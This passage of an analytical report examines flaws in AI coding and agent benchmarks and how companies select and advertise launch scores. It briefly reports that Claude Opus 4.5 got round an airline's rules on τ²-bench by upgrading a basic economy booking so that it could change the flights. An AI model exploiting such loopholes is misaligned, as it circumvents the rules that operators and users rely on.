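Datacurve reports that these graders make errors in 1.4% of trials, far below the rate it found for Pro's graders. A lower rate is believable because the design removes the main causes of unfair failures on SWE-bench, but the exact figure is less reliable because Datacurve was checking its own work. A grader that checks behaviour can still test for something the instructions leave out. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that DeepSWE's prompts are brief, unlike the detailed ones in Pro. Short prompts are closer to how people ask for work, but they leave more room for a reasonable solution that the grader's author didn't foresee.

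Outsiders can check some of this. Stanford's AIMS Lab lists 36,289 graded attempts by 68 agents and has fitted a model that gives each agent a single ability score and each task a single difficulty score. On attempts not used to fit it, the model gave a randomly chosen success a higher chance of succeeding than a randomly chosen failure about 84.5% of the time. That would be surprising if the graders often made random mistakes. But a task whose grader always rejects correct solutions would look just like a hard task, so this check doesn't replace reading the code.

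The benchmark's small size is another limitation. With 113 tasks, a score of 60% from one run has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The leaderboard's four runs per agent reduce only the part of that error caused by random variation between runs.

DeepSWE's protection against memorised answers will probably also weaken. Epoch AI and the Stanford lab say its tasks come from open-source projects, although DeepLearning.AI's article says they come from private code. Only the solutions were new, and the benchmark is now available under an open licence, so future models could train on it. Artificial Analysis has replaced Pro with DeepSWE in two of its indices, which gives companies more reason to do well on DeepSWE.

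### Keeping the tasks private

Keeping tasks secret makes it harder for models to learn the answers. PyTorchKR reports that 60% of the current Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, published in October 2026, comes from private tests or tests with withheld answers.

Keeping tasks private also makes their faults harder to find. OpenAI could audit 731 of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because Scale AI had published them, but outsiders couldn't audit the other 1,134. If those had the same faults, their scores would look valid and nobody outside Scale AI could show otherwise. Independent results are scarce even for public benchmarks. A study cited in the Hugging Face guide found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs it examined had a score from only one organisation.

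Private tasks don't always stay private, because testing a model that runs only on its maker's servers normally requires sending the tasks there. Google DeepMind has piloted evaluations in a secure computing environment that hides the tasks from the model's owner and the model's internal parameters from the evaluator. This method doesn't establish whether the tests are fair.

As a compromise, Ghosh and colleagues suggest keeping the tasks private but publishing the harness, the scoring method and the reasons for the design. Outsiders could then find faults such as a grader that shares a container with the agent. They would still miss a test that contradicts the task's instructions, because they would need to see both. An independent auditor with access to the private tasks could find such contradictions.

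Outsiders can sometimes run private benchmarks too. In *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) describes testing six open models on a Google engineering benchmark that the article calls private, and publishes the code for doing so. The scores therefore depend less on one organisation, but running the benchmark does not check whether its answers are correct.

### Human experts and model judges

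Experts can judge work that no program can grade, and they can accept good solutions that nobody anticipated. But expert grading takes a lot of time. Even at ten minutes per attempt, one expert would need about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work, to grade the 36,289 DeepSWE attempts.

Experts also disagree and make mistakes. METR's maintainers, for example, turned down fixes that their own projects had merged. In *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026), a human reviewer mislabelled nine failures by two agents that analyse supply-chain data. The researchers corrected the labels after automated graders flagged the cases.

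Language models are much cheaper judges, but their strictness depends on the model and the prompt. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Judges at the level of GPT-4.1 consistently marked too many failures as passes, even when they had the airline's or shop's policy. A stronger reasoning model did better without the policy, but became too strict when given it.

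The judges most often missed failures that involved changes to the database. The researchers caught these with a simple program. For each type of request, they decided in advance whether the agent should change anything, and the program checked whether it had. The stronger judge was not significantly better than this program, which uses no model.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the information it is given. In the supply-chain study, a judge given the full record of an agent's actions caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms on 10% of successes. A judge given only the text caught about as many failures but raised five times as many false alarms.

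A sensible approach is to have programs check everything that has a definite answer, models grade the rest, and people grade a sample to measure how often the models are wrong. Steunebrink and colleagues recommend a pilot with human judges for this purpose.

### Strict or lenient, fixed or current

Some of these remedies conflict. Loosening a test reduces the number of correct solutions that fail, but usually more wrong ones pass, and the better choice depends on which model is being tested. For example, a strict grader might fail 20% of correct solutions and pass 2% of wrong ones, while a lenient grader might fail 2% of correct solutions and pass 15% of wrong ones.

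| Agent's true success rate | Trials misgraded by the strict grader | Trials misgraded by the lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6% | 12.4% |
| 80% | 16.4% | 4.6% |

Overly strict tests reject some correct solutions, so they cause more grading errors as agents improve and submit more of them. This may be one reason why such tests on SWE-bench attracted so much attention only once models had become good at the benchmark.

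Developers can instead add the missing requirements to the instructions, as Scale AI did for Pro, but this gives the agent part of the answer. Writing graders that check behaviour avoids that problem but takes much more work per task.

Freezing a benchmark's environment at release, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, involves a similar tradeoff. They found that 13 of 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld had broken because the live websites they used had changed. The graders looked for parts of pages that no longer existed, which made the score of one agent, UI-TARS, 28 points too low on those 46 tasks. Frozen copies would have prevented this, but they become less like the web people use over time, and models have longer to learn the answers.

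Steunebrink and colleagues want benchmark tasks to be about as hard as the best current models can handle. Such tasks separate today's leading models well, but maintainers have to keep replacing them, so scores from different years can't be compared. Maintainers could keep a fixed set of tasks for measuring progress and a changing set for comparing new models, and report the two separately. Steunebrink and colleagues also want benchmark results to include more than an average, so that developers can see what kinds of task an agent fails.

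### What to check in a published score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, requirements that the tests assume without stating, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Few published scores come with all of that, but a buyer or journalist can still check several things:

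- **Who ran the test?** A result that an outside group has reproduced deserves more trust than one that only the model's maker has reported.
- **Were the conditions the same for both models?** Look for the benchmark version, the harness, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts and the cost. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that even the papers that introduce agentic benchmarks often leave out such details.
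- **Has anyone audited this version?** If the score is higher than the share of tasks that auditors consider sound, ask how the agent passed the others.
- **Could the agent have found the answers?** Check whether it had internet access or the project's later history, and whether anyone read the records of its attempts.
- **What does an agent that does nothing score?** On τ-bench's airline tasks, the answer was 38%.
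- **Is the lead larger than the uncertainty?** On a benchmark of about 100 tasks, a lead of a few points may be due to chance.
- **Is the tested system the one on sale?** Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, warn that results from a test harness may not carry over to a product with different tools, permissions and safeguards.

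## Do AI companies advertise models on flawed evaluations?

AI companies regularly publicise models with scores from benchmarks that have serious flaws. Whether a particular launch misled anyone depends on four questions:

1. Did the launch feature a benchmark with serious flaws?
2. Had anyone published those flaws by then?
3. Did the company tell readers about them?
4. Would correct scores have changed the launch's message?

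Where a company puts a score also matters. The launch page has a short text and often a table that compares the model with its rivals. Many companies also publish a much longer document, called a system card or model card, which fewer customers will read. The text of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* mentions Frontier-Bench, OSWorld 2.0 and several other benchmarks, but not SWE-bench, for which Anthropic reported the model's scores in its system card.

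### Launches before and after the audits

Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after OpenAI's February 2026 audit. AllThings.How gives 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* gives 88.6% for that model, and gmagazine gives 96.0% for Claude Opus 5. Digital Applied (2026) lists a SWE-Bench Pro score of 55.1% among those Google announced for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and The Decoder reports 80.3% on the same benchmark for Claude Fable 5. The table, which doesn't cover every launch, compares these and other examples with the dates when auditors published the flaws.

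| Benchmark | Flaws published | Launches before | Launches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 2025, by Zhu and colleagues | Models from every frontier lab, according to Kang | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), on the successor τ²-bench |
| SWE-bench Verified | February 23, 2026, by OpenAI | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9%; IQuest-Coder-V1 (around January 2026), 81.4%, later corrected to 76.2% | Claude Opus 4.7 (spring 2026), 87.6%; Claude Opus 4.8 (May), 88.6%; Claude Opus 5 (July), 96.0% |
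| SWE-Bench Pro | July 8, 2026, by OpenAI, after smaller reviews in February and May | Claude Opus 4.7, 64.3%; Gemini 3.5 Flash (May), 55.1%; Claude Opus 4.8, 69.2%; Claude Fable 5 (June), 80.3% | Claude Opus 5 (July 24), 79.2%; Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1), 81.2% |

By early September 2026, OpenAI, Google and Meta had no τ-bench or SWE-bench scores in their new launch tables. Anthropic had dropped SWE-bench Verified from its main summary of results but kept SWE-bench Pro.

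Any of the companies could have discovered how well an agent that does nothing scores on τ-bench, because running one costs almost nothing. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it used τ²-bench and disclosed a different flaw, a loophole in the airline policy that the model had found by upgrading a basic economy booking so that it could change the flights. Anthropic also discussed such loopholes in the system card. Its announcement presented the episode as a sign that the model had become too capable for the test, so the disclosure was also good publicity.

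OpenAI warned in 2024 that some of Verified's tasks were probably in models' training data, and Yu and colleagues found weak tests in the benchmark in 2025. Neither warning was as serious as the February audit's findings, and companies kept treating the benchmark as a standard part of a launch. OpenAI also left 23 of the 500 tasks out of its scores for o3 and o4-mini, which could reverse a close comparison with a model that attempted them all.

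Google and Anthropic had a good reason to feature Pro in the spring, because OpenAI was then recommending it. But OpenAI retracted its recommendation 16 days before Anthropic published its card for Opus 5, and almost eight weeks before the card for Fable 5.1. In the Fable 5.1 card's entry on Pro, Anthropic describes it as a set of problems from actively maintained projects and reports a score of 81.2%, without mentioning that auditors had judged about 30% of the public tasks to be broken.

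The next entry in the same card covers DeepSWE, where Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%. Here Anthropic does warn that the hidden tests often fit a single reference solution, and that some of Fable 5.1's solutions failed because they were more thorough than the task required. This is a useful warning about a benchmark whose makers report very few grading errors, although Anthropic doesn't say how many trials the problem affected. But across the two entries, Anthropic warns about unfair tests only for the benchmark where Fable 5.1 did relatively badly.

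Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic gives caveats that count against its model. The model scored 91.3% without tools on ArXivMath, a set of problems from recent mathematics papers, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 86.7%. Anthropic warned that the model's training data may have included some of those papers. The missing caveat on Pro therefore doesn't reflect a general policy of hiding problems with good scores.

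### Would corrected scores have changed the message?

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 is the clearest example of a company featuring Pro prominently. Anthropic compared the model with rivals in a table on the launch page, and The Decoder's report listed the Pro result first among the individual scores, with Fable 5 at 80.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%.

That lead of 21.7 points is about 159 tasks. OpenAI's two counts of broken tasks were 200 and 249. These tasks could account for the whole lead only if Fable 5 passed about 159 more of them than GPT-5.5 did. None of the corrections to other benchmarks changed the gap between two agents by nearly that much. Fable 5 would therefore probably still lead without the broken tasks, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

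The test setup could distort that comparison more than the broken tasks. A higher reasoning setting and a looser budget earlier raised GPT-5's score on Pro by 18.5 points, nearly as much as Fable 5's lead.

The comparison between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 is much less reliable. They scored 81.2% and 80% on Pro, a difference of about nine tasks, so repairing the broken tasks could easily reverse their order. But Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 is the better model hardly depends on Pro, because Anthropic also reports much larger gains in the card, including a rise from 24.7% to 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific work on the command line.

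OpenAI's engineers found flaws in 82 of the 500 tasks in Verified. Opus 4.7's score of 87.6% amounts to 438 tasks, so even if it passed all 418 of the others, it must have passed at least 20 of the flawed ones. The minimum is 25 for Opus 4.8 and 62 for Opus 5. Opus 4.7 passed 34 more tasks than Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%, and the flawed tasks could account for some, all or none of that gain. The score was therefore no longer good evidence for an advertisement that Opus 4.7 was better at programming, though the claim may well have been true.

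For τ-bench, the answer depends on how often each model properly refused the impossible requests, which the published scores don't reveal.

### Four launches in one week

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models in the first week of September 2026 and reported results on DeepSWE 1.1. Marie observes that someone who saw only the published numbers might conclude that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, with Fable 5.1 far behind.

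The table shows each company's published scores, in per cent. The Google column comes from Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026), which transcribes a table that Google published as an image. The Meta column comes from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*.

| Model | In Anthropic's card | In Google's table | In Meta's table | In OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4 | – | – | 67.4 |
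| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 73.7 | – | 73.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | – | 75.4 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 72.7 | 73.0 | 72.7 |

Each of DeepSWE's 113 tasks is worth about 0.9 points, so Muse Spark's lead over Gemini is about two tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over Gemini is less than one. Only Fable 5.1's score is clearly different from the others. OpenAI's table also puts it below the older Fable 5, at 69.9%. Anthropic chose to include this disappointing result in its card.

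The companies also produced their scores in different ways. Anthropic averaged five trials per task and normally used the highest reasoning effort. OpenAI says its scores are the highest achieved at any effort setting. Meta ran its own model at its maximum setting. Google's launch table doesn't give the effort setting or the harness for DeepSWE.

Reporting only the best score from several settings tends to raise the result, even if all the settings are equally good. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are five settings and each score varies by about 1.5 points from run to run. The best of the five scores will then be about 1.7 points too high on average. A lead of 0.3 points could therefore come from the choice of which run to publish.

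Another weakness of Meta's comparison is that its first-place score and the scores it beat came from different sources. According to Marie, Meta ran Muse Spark itself and took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026) reports that Meta's 75.4% wasn't on that leaderboard two days after the launch.

### How companies reuse each other's figures

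Marie found signs that OpenAI had taken parts of its table from other companies' announcements. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI listed 55.8% for Fable 5.1, 42.0% for Fable 5, 52.3% for Opus 5 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the same four figures as in Anthropic's table. It also listed Google's figure of 19.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Vellum recorded the same Claude scores from OpenAI's announcement, along with 57.7% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's page now lists 57.9% for Astra, 52.6% for Opus 5 and 44.5% for Fable 5. The Fable 5 score matches the public leaderboard. OpenAI seems to have corrected or updated the row after the launch, so accurate quotations of the page can differ depending on when they were taken.

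Reusing a published score is acceptable. Marie argues that it can be better than rerunning a competitor's model in a harness that doesn't suit it. A rival might also reasonably object to a poor score that OpenAI had produced itself. But it is misleading when a company tunes the setup for its new model and compares the result with old scores from other setups, because the table then appears to show models tested under the same conditions.

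Google and Meta say where their comparison figures come from, though not always in the launch table. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, an earlier evaluation note, says that non-Gemini results come from the models' providers unless otherwise stated. Marie reports the same rule for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), refers readers to a separate page for these details. Anthropic and OpenAI put more of this information next to the results or in footnotes.

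Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for the first Muse Spark, says that Meta gave each rival the more favourable of two scores, the rival's own and Meta's attempt to reproduce it. That rule was unusually generous. For Muse Spark 1.3, however, Meta chose among its own runs, official leaderboards and providers' disclosures, according to Marie, which leaves more room to pick scores that suit Meta.

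A footnote naming the source doesn't make scores from different tables comparable. Companies report widely different scores for Opus 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks. They also differ on GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 46.7% in Meta's table and 18.1% in OpenAI's. Muse Spark 1.3's 49.6% in Meta's table is therefore no evidence that it is better than GPT-6 Astra, which scores 41.4% in OpenAI's.

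### Why Claude Opus 5 has four scores on one benchmark

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Each task has many checkpoints. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent reaches, and the strict score counts only tasks where it reaches all of them.

Anthropic's table gives Opus 5 a partial score of 75.4%, and Meta's gives it 68.3%. Steel.dev, a leaderboard that records who ran each test, helps explain the difference. The same model has at least four partial scores:

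| Score | Who ran the test | Conditions | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.6% | Anthropic, for the July launch | Average of five runs | Anthropic's card for Opus 5 |
| 75.4% | Anthropic, for the September launch | August version of the tasks, with later fixes and Anthropic's own | Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1; Google's table |
| 70.2% | The benchmark's authors | Official settings, only the tasks that work offline | OpenAI's table |
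| 68.3% | Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark | Highest effort, 500-step limit | Apparently Meta's table |

The link between Snorkel and Meta is a strong inference from matching scores. Snorkel's partial and strict scores were 68.31% and 31.43% for Opus 5, and 62.72% and 27.34% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All four match Meta's table when rounded to one decimal place.

Anthropic explains its change from 70.6% to 75.4% in the Fable 5.1 card. It used the August release of the benchmark and the developers' later fixes, and also repaired faults in task setup and grading that it had reported to them. It reran Opus 5 and Fable 5 under the same conditions, said the new results replaced its earlier figures, and warned against comparing them with scores on older versions. It left the cell for GPT-5.6 Sol empty. This is a good way to handle a flawed benchmark, although outsiders would need Anthropic's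 exact fixes to repeat the test.

Google then copied Opus 5's 75.4% into its own table, next to 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 62.6% was OpenAI's figure from Sol's launch, so at least two of the scores in that row came from different versions of the test. The mistake made Google's model look worse: Gemini trails Opus 5 by 16.4 points in the table, but would have trailed by 11.6 if Google had used Anthropic's July figure. This suggests that companies don't always choose the comparison that flatters them.

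Meta's choice of Snorkel's figure for Opus 5 was more flattering to Muse Spark 1.3. Muse Spark scored 66.9%, which was 1.4 points behind Snorkel's figure but would have been 3.7 points behind Anthropic's July figure. On the strict score, it was slightly ahead of Opus 5 in Snorkel's run, at 32.0% to 31.4%. Under the generous rule from the first Muse Spark, Meta would have used at least Anthropic's July figure. Still, Snorkel is one of the benchmark's creators, so its run is a respectable source, and arguably a better one than a rival's launch material. Using the 75.4% figure would have been less fair to Muse Spark, which hadn't benefited from Anthropic's repairs.

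OpenAI's table has no OSWorld score for Fable 5.1, which was Anthropic's best publicly available model for computer use. GPT-6 Astra therefore has the highest OSWorld score in the table, 72.6%, ahead of Opus 5's 70.2%. OpenAI says in a footnote that its Claude scores come from the official settings, not Anthropic's modified tasks and grading.

Above this table, OpenAI has a section headed "The world's best computer use model". A rough estimate suggests that Fable 5.1, had it been included, would have tied with Astra. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 2.5 points in Anthropic's tests. If that lead carried over to the offline tasks under official settings, Fable 5.1 would score about 72.7%, the same as Astra.

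### Headlines that go further than the scores

In the same announcement, OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". In OpenAI's own coding table, Astra leads three of six rows: Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE and a set of internal tasks. Fable 5 leads on both versions of FrontierCode, which checks whether code is fit to merge into a project. Opus 5 leads the last row, a coding index from Artificial Analysis, by 68.1 to 67.0.

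Astra's DeepSWE lead also depends on which rivals OpenAI included. Meta had reported 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, higher than Astra's 74.1%, but OpenAI's table omits Meta. The table includes Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came out on the same day as Muse Spark, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the omission. OpenAI may have been reluctant to use a score that only Meta had reported.

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed how they ran FrontierCode, but their scores still aren't an equal comparison. The benchmark fails a solution that changes files outside the task, even if the changes are helpful. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 did this less often when told to be brief, but it reported scores without that instruction. OpenAI told Astra to avoid unrelated changes and aim for clean code that a project could merge. It printed the instruction in a footnote, where it said that the instruction resembled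 one in its Codex product and that it hadn't optimised the wording for the test. Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%, but this difference doesn't show which model is better at the task.

OpenAI also calls Astra the world's "most intelligent" model, although Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in OpenAI's own table, below Fable 5.1's 65.7. Fixing flawed tasks wouldn't resolve this discrepancy, because OpenAI emphasised the results where its model was strongest, including very high scores in mathematics and abstract reasoning, and printed the less favourable index further down.

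Google made a more modest claim in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, saying that the model outperforms most larger frontier models on DeepSWE at a fraction of the cost. In Google's table, Gemini beats three of the four competing models, though it leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only about one task. The cost claim is more robust, since a change of a point or two in the scores would matter little next to the large difference in price. The table also shows Gemini scoring 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 51.8% for Opus 5, but the text doesn't mention this result.

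Google reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly above the scores it gave for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. IntuitionLabs cites an outside run in which the model scored 81.3%. Different harnesses could explain the gap, and the other models might also have scored lower in the outside setup. The outside result makes Google's narrow lead uncertain, but it isn't evidence that Google made up its score.

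### Deception, carelessness or the best measure available?

A company deceives its customers if it publishes a score to create an impression it knows is false. It is careless if it fails to check or explain something that it reasonably could have. Or it may know that a measure is imperfect but use it because no better one is available.

The last description fits most uses of SWE-bench Verified before February 2026 and of SWE-bench Pro before July. Companies needed a way to compare coding agents, buyers wanted familiar numbers, and no alternative was flawless. The survey of 168 benchmarks by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues found major faults in a much smaller share of tasks in Verified than in coding benchmarks as a whole. The survey missed many of Verified's faults, but it probably missed faults in other benchmarks too. A company that switched to another coding benchmark at random might have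 ended up with a worse one.

OpenAI also published both audits, which a company intent on hiding flaws would not have done, and in the first it disclosed signs that its own GPT-5.2 had learned answers to the test. By the second, OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting Pro. It retracted its recommendation of the benchmark the day before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack, and Anthropic's later table has Sol at 64.6% on Pro, far behind Fable 5. But the criticism was sound whatever the motive, because Scale AI's own revision found a similar share of tasks with comparable faults.

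Anthropic's use of Pro after July is harder to defend on the same grounds. By September it was also reporting DeepSWE, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4.0, so it had other measures of coding ability. It may have kept Pro so that readers could compare new models with old ones, which is reasonable, but it could have warned them about the audit in one sentence. Anthropic almost certainly knew about such a prominent audit of a benchmark it was using, so the omission was at least careless. No public evidence shows that Anthropic meant to mislead readers, and it had disclosed grading problems on other tests.

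Some errors look like carelessness because the company corrected them. In the original card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic said that the only questions it had trained the model on from ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, were the public training questions. It then disclosed that the training had also included the public test questions, and replaced a chart of public-test scores with results from questions it hadn't trained on. In the changelog of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also corrected its description of a change in grading. IQuestLab's inflated score on Verified and Sakana AI's overstated kernel results look like the same kind of error. The companies could have caught all these errors before publication, but nothing suggests that they made them deliberately.

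In the September tables, Google was careless about OSWorld versions, to its own disadvantage, and Meta's comparison used a legitimate source that happened to favour Meta. OpenAI disclosed its test conditions in unusual detail, but its tables only partly support its headlines. Those headlines are selective advertising, and a customer who read only them would overestimate Astra's lead. It is hard to call this concealment, though, because OpenAI printed the contrary figures on the same page.

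System cards also include results that an advertiser would rather leave out. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7, for instance, reported drops from 83.7% to 79.3% on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp and from 91.9% to 59.2% on one test of finding information in long documents.

None of this rules out deception, but proving it would usually require internal messages or records of unpublished tests. If a company tried ten setups and reported only the best, its launch table would look the same as if it had tried only one. Steel.dev lists a later Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 69.2% on OSWorld 2.0 and notes that this was the best of three runs. Readers know this only because Google disclosed it.

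## Why would a company rely on an evaluation it has reason to doubt?

A familiar score is useful to a company even if the test behind it is flawed. Customers and journalists want one number they can compare across models, and few have the time or knowledge to audit a benchmark. Heiner (2026) argues in the conference talk *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* that people therefore treat a ranking's popularity as a sign of its quality.

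### What a good score is worth

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks. It describes benchmarks as central to how companies release and market models, and cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Heiner writes that people have bet millions of dollars on which models will lead Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chat models.

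Spending and bets like these show that people pay attention to scores, but not that a higher score brings in investment. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues in a blog post, *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, that companies' valuations rise when they report good results and don't fall when academics question those results. If so, companies gain little by checking their results. But Reiter gives no data, and it would be hard to separate the effect of a score from that of the better model behind it.

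Careful evaluation is also expensive. Heiner estimates that a coding benchmark of 1,000 tasks would cost $15 million to build, if each task took an engineer 60 hours at $250 an hour. Replacing a third of the tasks each year, as they become too easy for models, would cost another $5 million a year. Cheaper methods include reusing public code, which models may have seen in training, and using only a small number of tasks.

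Academics could do some of this work, but they get little credit for it. Eriksson and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers value building models more than building datasets. They also cite a finding that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other fields. Reiter complains that academics benefit from showing good benchmark results, and that their colleagues place little value on careful experiments to support those results.

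### The cost of dropping a benchmark alone

A company that stops reporting a popular benchmark may look as if it has something to hide. Suppose two companies know a benchmark is flawed, and each has to decide whether to keep using it or switch to a better one. The payoffs in this table are invented, and each cell lists company A's payoff first and company B's second.

| | B keeps the old benchmark | B switches |
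|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the old benchmark** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **A switches** | 0, 3 | 4, 4 |

Both companies do best if they both switch, because they get accurate measurements and customers can still compare them. But if B keeps the old benchmark, A is better off keeping it too, so each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will switch with probability p, A's average payoff is 4p if it switches and 2 + p if it doesn't, so A should switch only if p is above two-thirds.

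A company can make switching less risky by publishing its reasons. If an audit raised the payoff for switching alone from 0 to 1, A would only need to think B was more likely than not to follow.

The problem is harder if a company gains a lot by being the only one to keep the old benchmark. If the 3s in the table were 5s, each company would do better by keeping the benchmark whatever the other did, even though both would prefer that both switched. Someone other than the companies would then have to change the payoffs. Artificial Analysis did something like this when it removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index, so that a good score on Pro no longer helped a company there.

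OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified months before Anthropic dropped it from its main results, which suggests that a company can drop a benchmark before all its rivals do without much harm to itself. But Verified was also becoming less useful for advertising, because the top scores were already so high that the next model could not look much better.

### Training towards what the test covers

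A benchmark can also distort what companies build, even if every task is fair and no answers leak. It covers only some of the abilities that matter, so a developer who knows which abilities it tests can concentrate on those. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a game between an evaluator and a developer.

The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then chooses a model to get the highest expected score, and the evaluator runs the test. The evaluator wants a model that does well on everything that matters to society, which the researchers write as

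value to society = Σ μ(f) × f(θ)

Here f(θ) is how well model θ does on task f, and μ(f) is how much that task matters. The evaluator doesn't know about every task that matters, and the developer may know about some that the evaluator has missed.

Suppose a model has two equally important skills, fixing bugs and explaining the fixes. Its developer has a limited training budget, so the squares of the two skill levels can add up to at most 1. The researchers use the same kind of budget in their simulations, but this two-skill example is only an illustration.

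| What the developer expects the test to cover | Fixing bugs | Explaining fixes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only fixing bugs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Fixing bugs (90% likely) or explaining (10%) | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Either one, with equal probability | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The model in the top row gets a perfect score on a public bug-fixing test but is the least useful of the three. Truong and colleagues prove that any fixed, published set of tasks that leaves something out can produce this kind of result.

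The evaluator can do better by keeping its tasks secret and drawing one at random. The developer's best choice is to prepare for every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely each one is. It has reason to prepare for a test of explaining fixes even if the evaluator doesn't have one, as long as it believes the evaluator might.

The benefit depends on how well the developer's beliefs match what matters to society. Truong and colleagues show that society loses at most 4B times the distance between the two, where B is the largest difference the choice of model can make on any task. The distance runs from 0, when the developer expects tasks exactly in proportion to their importance, to 1, when it expects only tasks that don't matter.

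Secrecy wears off as the developer sees which tasks come up. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each round and there are N possible tasks, the upper limit on the loss after t rounds is

4B × kt / (kt + N)

With 1,000 possible tasks and ten revealed per round, the limit reaches 9% of its maximum after ten rounds and 50% after a hundred. Revealing fewer tasks slows the increase but makes scores noisier, because the variance of an average over k tasks is roughly proportional to 1/k. The evaluator can also keep looking for abilities it has missed and add tasks to test them. In simulations with questions from the exam MMLU-Pro, this made the loss rise at first and then fall. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely adding new ones, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default.

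The model explains why a company might train towards a test it knows is incomplete, but nobody has tested it on real companies. The developer in the game cares only about its score, whereas a real company also has customers who will notice if its product is bad.

### Choosing which result to publish

A company can also improve its published score by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best. The most direct evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks chat models rather than agents. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings.

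In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled the site's comparisons between January and March 2025 and found 27 unreleased versions of Meta's models, shortly before Meta launched Llama 4, and ten of Google's. The companies didn't have to publish the results for versions they chose not to release. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, which doesn't name Meta, the company that tested 27 versions released one that entered the public ranking in second place.

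The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to see how much luck could affect the ratings. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the ratings of the identical copies were within the expected margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can pick the higher of two ratings benefits from this kind of error.

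The size of the benefit is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper inconsistently reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. Arena put the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. On the usual scale for such ratings, an 11-point lead raises a model's expected win rate from 50% to 51.6%, and a 100-point lead raises it to 64%.

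New votes remove the part of the benefit that comes from luck, but not the advantage of choosing the version that Arena's voters actually prefer. Arena approves of this choice because it helps companies find their best models. But the winning version might be best mainly at pleasing people who compare two short answers, and readers of the ranking can't tell how many other versions the company tried.

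Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as Arena had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where many of the paper's researchers work. Cohere's models compete on the site, so those researchers have an interest in the result too. Willison, a software developer, thought Arena's first replies missed the main problem, that companies could hide the scores of their rejected versions. In its longer response, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the new model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

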